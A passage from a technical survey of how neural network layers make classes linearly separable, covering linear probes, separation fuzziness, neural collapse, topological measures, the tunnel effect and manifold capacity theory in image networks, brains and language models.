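Liu and Yang state their theorem only for two classes. The one-versus-rest step should also extend this theorem to more classes if the cones are pointed for every pair of cells from different classes, because a union of finitely many classes still has finitely many cells.

### What chosen weights gain

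Weights adapted to the data can ignore directions that do not matter. In the example with the two round cones, the class depends only on $x_1$, and the function

$$1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-\tfrac12)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+\tfrac12)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-\tfrac12)$$

is at least 1 on the positive class and at most $-1$ on the negative one. It uses three units in one hidden layer, whatever the dimension. For $r=1{,}000$, a random network with a 75% chance of success needs at least 375 units in each of its two layers. Training can in principle find the three units, whereas a random layer must cover all the directions in which the classes extend.

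When the hidden layers are random and fixed, finding a separating hyperplane is a convex problem, so a support vector machine finds one for the training points whenever one exists. Training the hidden weights as well makes the problem non-convex and removes this guarantee.

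## What happens layer by layer in trained classifiers

A low training error shows that the classes are linearly separable in the last hidden layer, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers contributed. To find out, researchers record the outputs of every layer of a trained network and measure how far apart the classes are. They often reach different conclusions about which layers separate the classes depending on the measure they use, because each measure is sensitive to a different property of the data.

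### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the outputs of one layer while the network stays fixed. Its accuracy shows how well hyperplanes can divide the classes at that layer. Most probes choose the class with the highest score, so perfect accuracy establishes argmax separability but not one-versus-rest separability.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced these probes in 2016 and found that their accuracy rises steadily with depth in networks including large image classifiers. Training does not guarantee this rise, because the loss depends only on the network's final output. Probes can also reveal layers that contribute little. When Alain and Bengio gave a 128-layer network a shortcut from the input to layer 64, the probes showed that the skipped layers had learned nothing useful.

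Probe accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so it cannot measure changes that happen after the classes become separable. As Cover's theorem implies, a probe on a very wide layer can also fit any labels on its training points, so it needs a test on held-out points or a control with shuffled labels. A successful probe shows that the class can be read from a layer, but later layers may not use that information.

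### Separation fuzziness

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, use a measure that can keep changing after a probe has reached 100%. For $n$ points in $K$ classes, let $\bar x_k$ be the mean of class $k$, which has $n_k$ points, and let $\bar x$ be the overall mean. The spread within classes and the spread between them are the matrices

$$SS_w=\frac1n\sum_{k}\sum_{i}(x_{ki}-\bar x_k)(x_{ki}-\bar x_k)^{\top},\qquad SS_b=\frac1n\sum_k n_k(\bar x_k-\bar x)(\bar x_k-\bar x)^{\top}.$$

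The separation fuzziness is $D=\mathrm{Tr}(SS_w\,SS_b^{+})$, where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and $SS_b^{+}$ is the generalised inverse of $SS_b$. Lower values mean better separation. For two classes of equal size, $D$ is the average within-class variance along the line through the class means, divided by the square of half the distance between those means.

As an example, let class A be $(-3,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and class B $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. The means are $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, so

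$$SS_w=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad SS_b=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\frac14.$$

Some linear transformations change fuzziness substantially, although He and Su say that they leave it roughly unchanged. The invertible map $(x,y)\mapsto(x+y,\,y)$ puts both points of class A at a horizontal position of $-2$ and both points of class B at $2$, so $D$ falls to 0. The map $(x,y)\mapsto(x-y,\,y)$ raises $D$ to 1. Since invertible affine maps preserve linear separability, a fall in fuzziness does not by itself mean that a layer has disentangled anything.

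### Two measures based on hyperplanes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, measure how close two classes are to being linearly separable. They pair every point $a$ of one class with every point $b$ of the other, and find the largest share of pairs for which $w\cdot a>w\cdot b$, over all directions $w$. This share equals 1 exactly when the classes are linearly separable. Finding the best direction is NP-hard, and in practice too slow for large datasets, so they replace the count with a smoother ratio that has an exact solution. They track the measure in hidden layers during training, and report that it rises and falls with training accuracy.

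Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, require a half-space to contain the whole of a target class $A$, then count the points of the other class $B$ that it cannot avoid:

$$s(A,B)=1-\frac{1}{|A|}\min_{H\supseteq A}|B\cap H|.$$

This measure does not change under a one-to-one affine map, so when a layer's affine step is one-to-one, any gain must come from the activation function. Wei and colleagues use the data's position just before the activation to derive a lower bound on this gain. In all 8,202 controlled tests where the bound applied, the true gain was at least as large as the bound.

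The following tiny datasets show how far the measures can disagree.

| Data | Best linear accuracy | Fuzziness | Share of ordered pairs | $s(A,B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at $1$ and $9$, B at $-1$ and $-9$ | 100% | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| A: nine points at $1$, one at $-1$. B: the mirror image | 90% | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Eight points evenly spaced in the order AABABABB | 75% | 2.36 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Centred XOR | 75% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

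The second dataset has lower fuzziness than the first, although only the first is linearly separable. Fuzziness also fails on XOR, where the class means coincide. The matrix $SS_b$ and its generalised inverse are then zero, so fuzziness takes its lowest possible value even though no line can separate the classes. If the means were a tiny distance apart, the fuzziness would be very large.

The share of ordered pairs doesn't require a common threshold, so it can exceed the best linear accuracy, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues state. In the third dataset it is 13/16, but no threshold classifies more than 6 of the 8 points correctly. The directional measure is sensitive to outliers. In the second dataset, one stray point of class A forces the half-space to include all of class B, so the score drops to 0. The directional measure can also change when the classes swap roles. If A is at $-1$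 and $1$ and B is at $0$, then $s(A,B)=\tfrac12$ but $s(B,A)=0$.

### A roughly constant factor per layer

He and Su found that after enough training, each layer multiplies the fuzziness of the training data by about the same factor $\rho$, so that

$$D_l\approx\rho^{\,l}D_0$$

after $l$ layers. Their basic experiment used 1,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, with equal numbers from ten classes. They trained ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers of 100 units for 600 epochs (passes through the training data). In one 20-layer network $\rho$ was 0.818, which halves the fuzziness every three and a half layers. Over 19 hidden layers, that reduces it to about 2% of its initial value.

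*How Deep Is Deep Enough?* (2018) had already reported that a different separability score falls at every layer on simple datasets such as MNIST, so the new claim was that the rate of decline is constant. The 2018 score fell for tens of layers even in networks trained without labels, so some of the separation comes from grouping similar inputs.

Across nine combinations of depth and training method, the correlation between the logarithm of fuzziness and the layer number was between $-0.997$ and $-1$. However, uneven steps can also give a strong correlation. If the logarithm fell by 1, 3 and 5 units over three successive layers, the correlation would be $-0.96$. More importantly, He and Su tried several learning rates and kept the network that fitted the law best, so the experiments show that training can produce equal steps but don't measure how often it does.

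The law also held on CIFAR-10, with unequal class sizes, and in the convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG. In residual networks, it held only when He and Su counted each block as one step, and it was much less clear in ResNet-18 than in shallower residual networks. It was absent in the language model BERT and in networks trained without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's values across a batch of training examples. In a 20-layer network, the law appeared only around epoch 100, because the early layers learned faster at first. *A Spring-Block Theory of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) later mapped how the balance between nonlinearity and noise in training determines whether the shallow or the deep layers do more to separate the classes.

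He and Su give a reason why equal steps might be useful. Suppose two layers together reduce fuzziness to a quarter, and a disturbance adds 0.01 to each layer's factor. Factors of 0.5 and 0.5 then give $0.51^2=0.2601$, while factors of 0.25 and 1 give $0.26\times1.01=0.2626$, which is further from a quarter. The argument assumes that the disturbance is the same size at every layer, which He and Su concede is unlikely. They also compared two networks with similar training accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.85% for the network that followed the law and 19.67% for the other, which they trained with some weights frozen. This single comparison cannot show that the equal steps caused the difference.

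If $\rho$ did not depend on depth, adding layers would always reduce the final fuzziness, but in practice $\rho$ can rise as the network gets deeper. On Fashion-MNIST, the 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than the 8-layer ones. Final fuzziness was lowest at 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

### Neural collapse in the last layer

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained image classifiers well past zero training error and looked at the last hidden layer. The points of each class kept moving closer to their class mean. The means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. $K$ means arranged this way form a regular simplex, and the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$. For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.

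Complete collapse implies one-versus-rest linear separability. If the means have length 1, the function $\bar x_k\cdot x$ equals 1 on class $k$ and $-1/(K-1)$ on every other class, so a threshold of zero isolates class $k$. But classes can be separable without having collapsed. In He and Su's 20-layer network, the constant-factor law was visible at epoch 100, but the last layer's fuzziness kept changing until after epoch 400.

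To show that the angles between class means are equal, one has to check the individual cosines. Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the average cosine is $-1/(K-1)$ for any $K$ centred vectors of equal length. This follows from expanding the squared length of their sum, which is zero. For example, four means at the corners of a square have cosines of $0$ and $-1$, which average $-\tfrac13$, the same as in a regular simplex of four points. Abrahao withdrew some of his earlier results for this reason.

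Later researchers measured how much classes shrink at every layer, not just the last. Members of the original team told AIhub that collapse also occurs on test data, but much more slowly. A class that has shrunk to a point on the training set can therefore still be spread out on new images.

### Counting components and holes

*Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) measured the shape of each class with Betti numbers. $\beta_0$ is the number of separate pieces, and $\beta_1$ is the number of holes that a loop can go around. One of the paper's simulated datasets consists of nine discs of one class inside a sheet of the other. The discs have $\beta_0=9$ and $\beta_1=0$, and the sheet has $\beta_0=1$ and $\beta_1=9$ because the discs leave nine holes in it.

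"Topology of Deep Neural Networks" examines networks trained to classify the training data perfectly and make almost no errors on new data. It estimates Betti numbers, which count connected pieces and holes, from the points at each layer. By the output, each class had nearly always become a single piece without holes. The Betti numbers fell faster with ReLU than with tanh, which fits the theory because ReLU can merge points, while tanh with invertible weights cannot. Shallow networks made most of these changes in their final layers, and deep networks spread them out more evenly.

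Betti numbers describe each class on its own, so they cannot determine whether two classes are separable. For example, the upper half of a circle, including its end points, and the circle's centre are each one piece without holes, but no line separates them because the centre lies midway between the end points. Ren and Lim turned to linking numbers partly because these depend on how two classes lie relative to each other. Two interlocked rings and two rings far apart have the same Betti numbers but different linking numbers.

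### Early separation and late compression

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) found that layers contributed unequally to linear separability in deep image classifiers, including ones trained on CIFAR-10. Linear probes came close to their final accuracy partway through the network. The remaining layers, which the paper calls the tunnel, compressed the representations but hardly improved classification. A constant decline in fuzziness might therefore wrongly suggest that all layers contribute equally.

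The two findings are compatible. Suppose one layer has class A at $1$ and $3$ and class B at $-1$ and $-3$, and a later layer moves class A to $1.9$ and $2.1$ and class B to $-1.9$ and $-2.1$. A threshold at zero separates the classes in both layers, so probe accuracy stays at 100%, but fuzziness falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. In the tunnel, fuzziness can likewise keep falling by a constant factor with each layer after the classes have become separable.

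The tunnel appears early in training, and its length depends on how large the network is relative to the difficulty of the task. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes to classify data from a different source than the training set, probes on the tunnel layers did worse than probes on the layers before them. Compression can discard details that are irrelevant to the training classes but matter for new ones.

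Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* that training on high-resolution images with many classes greatly reduces the tunnel's compression and makes the representations more useful for other data. Experiments on CIFAR-10, which has small images and few classes, therefore make the tunnel look more common than it is.

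### Depth, width and position in 96 residual networks

Most layerwise studies plot a curve without testing whether a drop is larger than chance would produce. But *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) tested each layer of a CIFAR-10 network and found significant changes in class separation only in the third and fourth convolutional layers. Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, applied such tests on a much larger scale, using a measure of how much two classes overlap.

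To compute the measure, Majhi places a ball of radius $r$ around every point of both classes and finds the region where balls of one class overlap balls of the other. He calculates this region's Euler characteristic, which in the plane is the number of pieces minus the number of holes, and sums its absolute value over a range of radii to get a total for the pair of classes. He then shuffles the labels many times and divides the real total by the average total from the shuffled labels. The resulting interaction quotient is near 1 if the classes are no more separate than random groups, and near 0 if they hardly overlap. Because the calculation takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, Majhi first projects the data onto the five directions in which it varies most.

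Dividing by the shuffled total matters because layers differ in scale. Majhi first compared raw totals, which grow when the features spread out. As a result, every significant change in the first epoch of training looked like an increase in overlap, even though the ratios to the shuffled totals were falling.

The main experiment used 96 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with three stages of equal depth. The networks had 20, 32, 44 or 56 layers and standard or double width. They were trained with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and with or without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), and each combination was run from three random starts. Majhi compared networks that differed in only one of these respects. The table shows how many of the 45 pairs of classes became significantly more separate, and then how many became less so.

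| Change | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Test accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 20 to 56 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 25 | 0 / 11 | 0.0 |
| Width doubled | 0 / 0 | 0 / 6 | 1 / 0 | +1.4 |
| Weight decay added | 0 / 0 | 9 / 6 | 2 / 32 | +3.3 |
| Augmentation added | 11 / 2 | 24 / 1 | 44 / 0 | +5.5 |

A stage's position in the network strongly affected how separate the classes were, but making the network deeper or wider did not separate them more. In a 56-layer network, the average quotient was 0.72 after the first layer, then 0.63, 0.57 and 0.18 after the three stages. In 20-layer networks, training reduced the quotient in the last stage from 0.78 to 0.16 but barely changed it after the first layer. Most of the significant changes happened in the first eight of 80 epochs.

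This seems to contradict the finding that early layers separate the classes and later ones compress them, but the last stage of a 56-layer network contains 18 layers, so both processes could happen inside it. Measuring only at the end of each stage would not distinguish them. Also, the quotient measures overlap, which can keep shrinking after the classes become linearly separable. Depth may still help, since the shallowest network already had 20 layers and a much shallower one might well separate the classes less.

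Separation and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Weight decay raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while 32 pairs of classes became less separate in the last stage relative to random groups. Across all 96 networks, the quotients explained only about a third of the variation in test accuracy. A set of simpler measures, including linear probes, explained 99%, though Majhi notes that the accuracy of a late probe is nearly the same as test accuracy. For ranking pairs of classes by how easily a classifier confuses them, counting how many of each point's five nearest neighbours belong to the other class worked as well as the quotient.

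Majhi also trained a 20-layer network to memorise random labels. In its first layer and first two stages, the classes stayed as mixed as chance would make them, with average quotients between 0.99 and 1.02. They separated only in the last stage, where the average fell to 0.26 and all 45 pairs of classes were significantly separate.

### When more mixing helps

If separation were always beneficial, forcing classes together in the hidden layers should hurt. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, found the opposite. Their measure of mixing for $n$ points $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ is

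$$-\frac1n\sum_i\log\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how quickly the influence of distant points fades. The measure is high when a point's close neighbours mostly belong to other classes. Rewarding the network for high values in its hidden layers, while still training the output to classify, improved accuracy on new data. It also gave better estimates of uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Frosst and colleagues suggest that mixing encourages the network to learn features that several classes share, such as a texture or a pose.

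Classes that are mixed in this sense can still be linearly separable. For example, suppose class A consists of the points $(0,0)$, $(10,0)$ and $(20,0)$, and class B of $(0,1)$, $(10,1)$ and $(20,1)$. Every point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class, and with $T=1$ the measure is about 99, but the line $y=\tfrac12$ separates the classes. A network can therefore keep its classes mixed through most of its layers and still make them linearly separable in the last one.

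*Inversion Dynamics of Class Manifolds in Deep Learning Reveals Tradeoffs Underlying Generalisation* (Ciceri, Cassani et al., 2023) likewise argues that too much separation can lead to overfitting, because learning features that carry over to new data requires some mixing. Given this and the weight-decay results, low fuzziness or low overlap in a hidden layer is a poor target in itself.

### Language models

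A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. One can treat this as classification, where each context is a data point and the next token is its class. There are tens of thousands of classes, usually many more than a layer has features. The labels are also ambiguous, because different tokens can follow the same context. A network gives the same output for the same context, so it cannot separate these classes perfectly.

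Full neural collapse would be undesirable for a language model. "The capital of France is" and "Last summer we went to" can both precede "Paris", but only the first makes it nearly certain. If the last layer mapped both contexts to the same point, the model would have to assign "Paris" the same probability after each. Abrahao proves a version of this for categories of two tokens. If the choice between the tokens depends on context, the features within the category must keep a minimum spread.

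Abrahao also measured 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at the second-to-last layer. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance was among contexts that share a next token. Differences between groups of similar tokens accounted for only 4% to 12%. Larger models did not consistently have less spread within a token, so size does not seem to bring them closer to collapse. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) reports that a modified attention layer makes next-token classes more separable, though full collapse is not expected there either.

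It is less clear whether each layer contributes equally. In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) number the tokens in the vocabulary, fit a linear function of a layer's features to the number of the next token, and measure the share of variance the fit leaves unexplained. This share falls by a nearly constant factor per layer in models that include GPT-2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mamba. In one model with a billion parameters, the pattern appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. It did not appear in T5, or in BERT when the task was to predict the next token.

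This is weak evidence about separability, because the numbering of tokens is largely arbitrary. Renumbering the vocabulary would change the measure without moving any data points. The effect can also be small. In GPT-1, the factor is about 0.993 per layer, so the unexplained share falls by only about 7% over its 12 layers.

Linear probes that predict tokens directly show less even change across layers. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026), an ordinary 12-layer Transformer kept information about the previous token until near the end and then switched abruptly to predicting the next one. The probe's loss on the previous token rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12.

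The pattern changes again when the classes are properties of a whole text, such as its topic or sentiment. In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026), probes trained on three text-classification datasets were most accurate in the early to middle layers. The features lined up with the vectors that the model uses to choose its output token only in the last layers. The early separation resembles that in image classifiers, but the late layers prepare an output token instead of compressing the classes. Majhi's results for BERT vary with the data. On newsgroup topics, the average quotient fell from 0.55 in the middle of the network to 0.46 at the end, while on Wikipedia categories it was 0.15 in the middle and 0.16 at the end.

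## How the shape of class manifolds sets what a hyperplane can split

A linear probe can reach 100% accuracy on each of two layers but need several times as many units from one as from the other. A theory that began in neuroscience predicts this number from the shape of the class manifolds. A class manifold is the set of points that the inputs of one class produce at a layer.

### Untangling in the visual system

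A glimpse of a face produces a pattern of activity in the roughly one million neurons that carry signals out of the eye. This pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As the face turns, moves or changes size, the point moves along a curved surface with only a few dimensions, which DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, call the object's manifold. They compare the manifolds of two faces to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets do not touch, so the retina contains the information that distinguishes the faces, but no hyperplane separates the two manifolds. DiCarlo and Cox propose that the brain areas that support recognition untangle the manifolds step by step, until a single neuron that thresholds a weighted sum of its inputs can identify the object.

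Their main evidence comes from recordings of about 200 neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, the last of these areas. Linear classifiers accurately read an object's category from the neurons' activity within 300 milliseconds, even when the object's position and size varied. Nonlinear classifiers did hardly any better. The same classifiers failed on a simulated population of 200 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

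This comparison is between real and simulated neurons, with the same small number for each area. V1 has about 100 times as many neurons as the eye has output cells, and extra dimensions make separation easier, so a failure with 200 neurons does not show that a linear readout of all of V1 would fail. The paper's pictures of untangled face manifolds are even weaker evidence because they come from 500 simulated inferotemporal neurons. DiCarlo and Cox specified these neurons' responses directly and acknowledge that nobody yet knew how to compute such responses from real images.

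Manifolds can be untangled without shrinking to points as they do in neural collapse. Inferotemporal neurons respond differently when an object moves or turns, and DiCarlo and Cox consider this an advantage. If the manifolds are flat and roughly parallel, one direction in the space can encode the object's identity and another its pose.

### Counting classes per feature

In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) calculate how many manifolds a hyperplane can separate. They take $P$ manifolds in a space of $N$ features and give each manifold a random label, $+1$ or $-1$, which applies to all its points. They ask whether a hyperplane through the origin can put every manifold on the side that matches its label. When $P$ and $N$ are large, such a hyperplane almost always exists if $P/N$ is below a critical value, and almost never exists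 if $P/N$ is above it. This critical value is the manifold capacity, $\alpha$.

If every manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2, the threshold in Cover's theorem. The opposite extreme is a manifold that fills an entire flat subspace of dimension $D$. A hyperplane that does not cut such a subspace must run parallel to it, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to $PD$ directions in total. That leaves $N-PD$ dimensions in which to split $P$ points, which is possible up to about $P=2(N-PD)$. Solving for the ratio gives

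$$\alpha=\frac{2}{1+2D}.$$

With 1,000 features, a hyperplane can split about 2,000 points into two random classes, but only about 95 ten-dimensional subspaces. The capacity for bounded $D$-dimensional manifolds lies between the capacity for points and the capacity for $D$-dimensional subspaces.

### Radius and dimension

Balls show how capacity depends on a manifold's size and dimension. Suppose each manifold is a $D$-dimensional ball of radius $R$, with a random orientation and a random centre at distance 1 from the origin. Scale the weight vector so that its dot product with a random centre is a standard Gaussian variable. The part of the weight vector that lies within the ball's $D$ dimensions then has length about $\sqrt D$. The ball's worst-placed point is therefore about $R\sqrt D$ closer to the wrong side than its centre is. This is also the ball's Gaussian width, which governs how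 wide random layers must be.

Splitting balls is thus like splitting points with a required margin. For large $D$, the formula of Chung and colleagues works out as

$$\frac1\alpha\approx(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa)+\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa),\qquad \kappa=\frac{R\sqrt D}{\sqrt{1+R^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and $\varphi$ its density. For $R=0$ this gives $\alpha=2$ again. When $\kappa$ is large, it simplifies to $\alpha\approx(1+R^{-2})/D$.

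| Radius $R$ | Dimension $D$ | Capacity $\alpha$ | Balls per 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.24 | 1,240 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.52 | 520 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.34 | 340 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.048 | 48 |

In 100 dimensions, balls with a radius of a tenth of their distance from the origin have about a quarter of the capacity of points. Capacity stays substantial as the dimension grows only if the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt D$.

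Real classes are not balls, so Chung and colleagues define an effective radius and dimension for any shape. The weight vector of the hyperplane with the largest margin is a weighted sum of points, at most one from the convex hull of each manifold. They call these anchor points. A manifold's anchor point moves when the labels or the other manifolds change, and only the places it visits matter for separation. The effective radius $R_M$ is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor point from the manifold's centre, in units of the centre's distance from the origin. The effective dimension is

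$$D_M=\big\langle(t\cdot\hat s)^2\big\rangle,$$

where $\hat s$ is the direction from the centre to the anchor point, $t$ is a Gaussian vector that represents the pull of all the other manifolds, and the brackets denote an average over $t$. If $D_M$ is at least about 5, the manifolds have nearly the same capacity as balls with radius $R_M$ and dimension $D_M$.

The effective dimension can be far below the number of dimensions a class occupies. For a small ellipsoid with semi-axes $R_i$, it is $(\sum R_i^2)^2/\sum R_i^4$. An ellipsoid with ten semi-axes of length $r$ and 190 of length $0.1r$ occupies 200 dimensions, but its effective dimension is about 14. Chung and colleagues modelled one class of photographs in the last layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, as an ellipsoid with 1,023 axes. Its effective dimension was about 15 when the ellipsoid was small, but rose towards 1,023 as they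 enlarged it without moving its centre and the short axes began to matter.

### Correlations between classes

The formula for balls assumes that the centres point in unrelated directions. If all centres instead share a common component, so that the cosine between any two of them is 0.75, this component doesn't help separate randomly labelled classes, because it pushes them all towards the same side. Only the rest of each centre helps, and it has length 0.5 instead of 1. For balls with $R=0.1$ and $D=100$, the radius relative to this useful part doubles to 0.2, and the capacity falls from 0.52 to 0.21.

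Correlations between the directions in which classes vary have the opposite effect. If all the manifolds are parallel $D$-dimensional subspaces, the weight vector has to be orthogonal to only $D$ directions instead of $PD$, and the capacity stays close to 2.

### Capacity in trained image networks

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured these quantities in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They used 50 classes at a time and sampled 4,096 units from each layer. Some manifolds contained all of a class's roughly 1,000 images, and others contained only the 10% that a trained network assigned to the class most confidently. They also made smooth manifolds by shifting or shearing a single image by up to 16 pixels.

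For the confident images in AlexNet, the effective dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer before the output. The radius fell from above 1.4 at the input to 0.8. Capacity started near its value for random groups of images and ended about ten times higher. For the most strongly varied smooth manifolds, capacity rose almost a hundredfold.

Two controls show that this improvement comes from training and depends on the classes. In networks with random weights, capacity hardly rose, and the correlations between class centres stayed high. When Cohen and colleagues assigned the images to classes at random, capacity, radius and dimension barely changed across the layers of the trained network. The values for these random classes were similar to those for the true classes at the input, so the pixels of a real class have little more usable structure than those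 of a random group of photographs.

The rounded values for AlexNet show that capacity can differ between layers even when a probe's training accuracy does not. Near the input, a radius of 1.4 and a dimension of 80 give a capacity of 0.019 in the formula for balls. Near the output, a radius of 0.8 and a dimension of 20 give 0.11. Fifty classes would then need about 2,700 units near the input but only about 440 near the output. With all 4,096 units, a hyperplane could make almost any two-way split of these images in either layer, so a probe's training accuracy would be 100% in both.

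The formula can also be used to separate the effects of dimension and radius. Reducing only the dimension from 80 to 20 raises the capacity to 0.070, while reducing only the radius raises it to 0.031. Cohen and colleagues made a similar comparison layer by layer. Balls with the measured dimension but the radius fixed at its input value had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. The capacity of balls with the measured radius but the input dimension improved only slightly. In direct interventions on the data, enlarging each manifold around its centre lowered capacity, and randomising the positions of the centres raised it, especially in the first layers.

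A single operation often makes classes easier to separate in one respect and harder in another. ReLU usually reduced the radius and the correlations between centres but increased the dimension. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of the image, reduced radius and dimension but usually increased the correlations. Only sequences of convolution, ReLU and pooling consistently reduced the correlations and tended to reduce radius and dimension. Random weights may achieve so little because these gains and losses have to balance in the right way.

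### Readouts with more than one hyperplane

Capacity for a single hyperplane rises mostly in the last few layers. In *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information*, Mignacco, Chou and Chung (2024) used a more powerful readout to test whether the early layers also do something useful. They cut the feature space into $2^K$ regions with $K$ fixed hyperplanes through the origin and gave each region its own linear classifier. If the cutting hyperplanes are mutually perpendicular, random points divide evenly among the regions. Each classifier can then separate $2N$ points, so the total capacity is $2^{K+1}$.

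They applied this readout to ResNet-50, with 50 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. With one region, capacity stayed nearly flat until the last layers. With two, changes were already detectable in the early layers. To reach a capacity of 0.1, the readout needed 16 regions at the first hidden layer but only one at the last layer. The early layers therefore simplify the boundary between classes before the classes become much easier to split with a single hyperplane.

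The result also depends on how the network was trained. In the network trained with class labels, capacity dipped after the input and then rose steadily. In a version trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image, capacity rose in the early layers and fell towards the output. Forming the regions by cutting along directions in which the data vary strongly gave a higher capacity than cutting at random, so the measured capacity depends on the readout as well as the layer.

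### Brain recordings and language models

In brain recordings, researchers usually observe only a small sample of neurons, so a per-neuron measure is useful. In *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) developed GLUE, a method that links the measured geometry of neural manifolds to their capacity. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* uses GLUE to examine how learning changes the separability of activity patterns in a brain network for smell. It stresses that capacity reflects how many randomly chosen neurons a decoder needs, not how well the best decoder performs with access to every neuron.

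The results also depend on which responses researchers group into one manifold. *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy* measures capacity in two ways. One analysis pools the responses to a sound frequency across all intensities, so a manifold has a large radius if the neurons are sensitive to intensity. The other treats every combination of frequency and intensity as its own manifold.

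This work has only begun for language models. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks the capacity of concept manifolds as a model reasons, whereas the studies of image networks compare layers. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) uses capacity to study how networks learn features during training.

### Random splits and the splits a task needs

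A classifier for 50 classes needs at most to separate each class from the rest, not to split the classes into two arbitrary groups. Suppose the classes are 50 evenly spaced points on a circle. A line can separate any one point from the other 49, so the representation is linearly separable in the one-versus-rest sense. But lines can produce only 2,452 of the more than $10^{15}$ possible two-way splits, so the representation would do very poorly if judged on random two-way labels.

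Chung and colleagues also consider groups of unequal size, separated by a hyperplane that need not pass through the origin. If one random point in 50 has a positive label, their formula gives a capacity of about 11.5, compared with 2 for equal groups. This advantage disappears for large manifolds, because the weight vector must then be nearly perpendicular to all of their directions, whatever the labels are. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) gives each manifold a real number as its label and allows the labels to correlate with the manifolds' centres and axes. For example, the label could be an object's size, with larger objects producing stronger responses.

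The theory is exact only for infinitely many features and manifolds. To test it at realistic sizes, Cohen and colleagues projected the data onto random subspaces of decreasing dimension and found the dimension at which half of all random splits failed. The measured capacities agreed well with the theory. They changed only modestly with the number of classes and seemed to level off at about 50 classes. Manifold radius and dimension were stable above several hundred units. The study of sound sampled only 40 neurons, so its values are safer for comparing brain areas than as absolute capacities.

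The calculation also assumes that the classes are separable. It takes the shape of one class at a time and treats the others as randomly placed, apart from a correction for components that the centres share. If two dog breeds overlapped while 48 other classes were well apart, the average capacity could remain high even though no hyperplane could separate the two breeds.

Capacity, like separation fuzziness, can improve without any disentangling. Suppose the class centres differ only in the first 100 coordinates and the images within each class vary only in the next 100. An invertible layer that divides the second set of coordinates by ten shrinks every radius tenfold and raises the capacity measured by random projection. Exactly the same splits remain possible, but a readout needs fewer units to make them.

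Capacity describes only known points. Cohen and colleagues expect that manifolds with a smaller radius and dimension will also make new images easier to classify, but they did not test this. Related work by Chung's group suggests that the best geometry can change during learning. According to the Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, compressed neural codes with few dimensions generalise best early on, while codes with more dimensions become better as experience accumulates. This is consistent with the capacity results, because a code can have many dimensions overall while each class varies in only a few.

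## Whether training finds a separating map

Training may not find a separating network even when one is proven to exist. The proof can choose the weights using everything known about the problem, whereas gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss, a measure of error on the training data. It can stall where no small change reduces the loss, or cross a nearly flat stretch so slowly that training ends first. On the linked rings, for example, some GELU networks separated the classes completely, but the average run did not.

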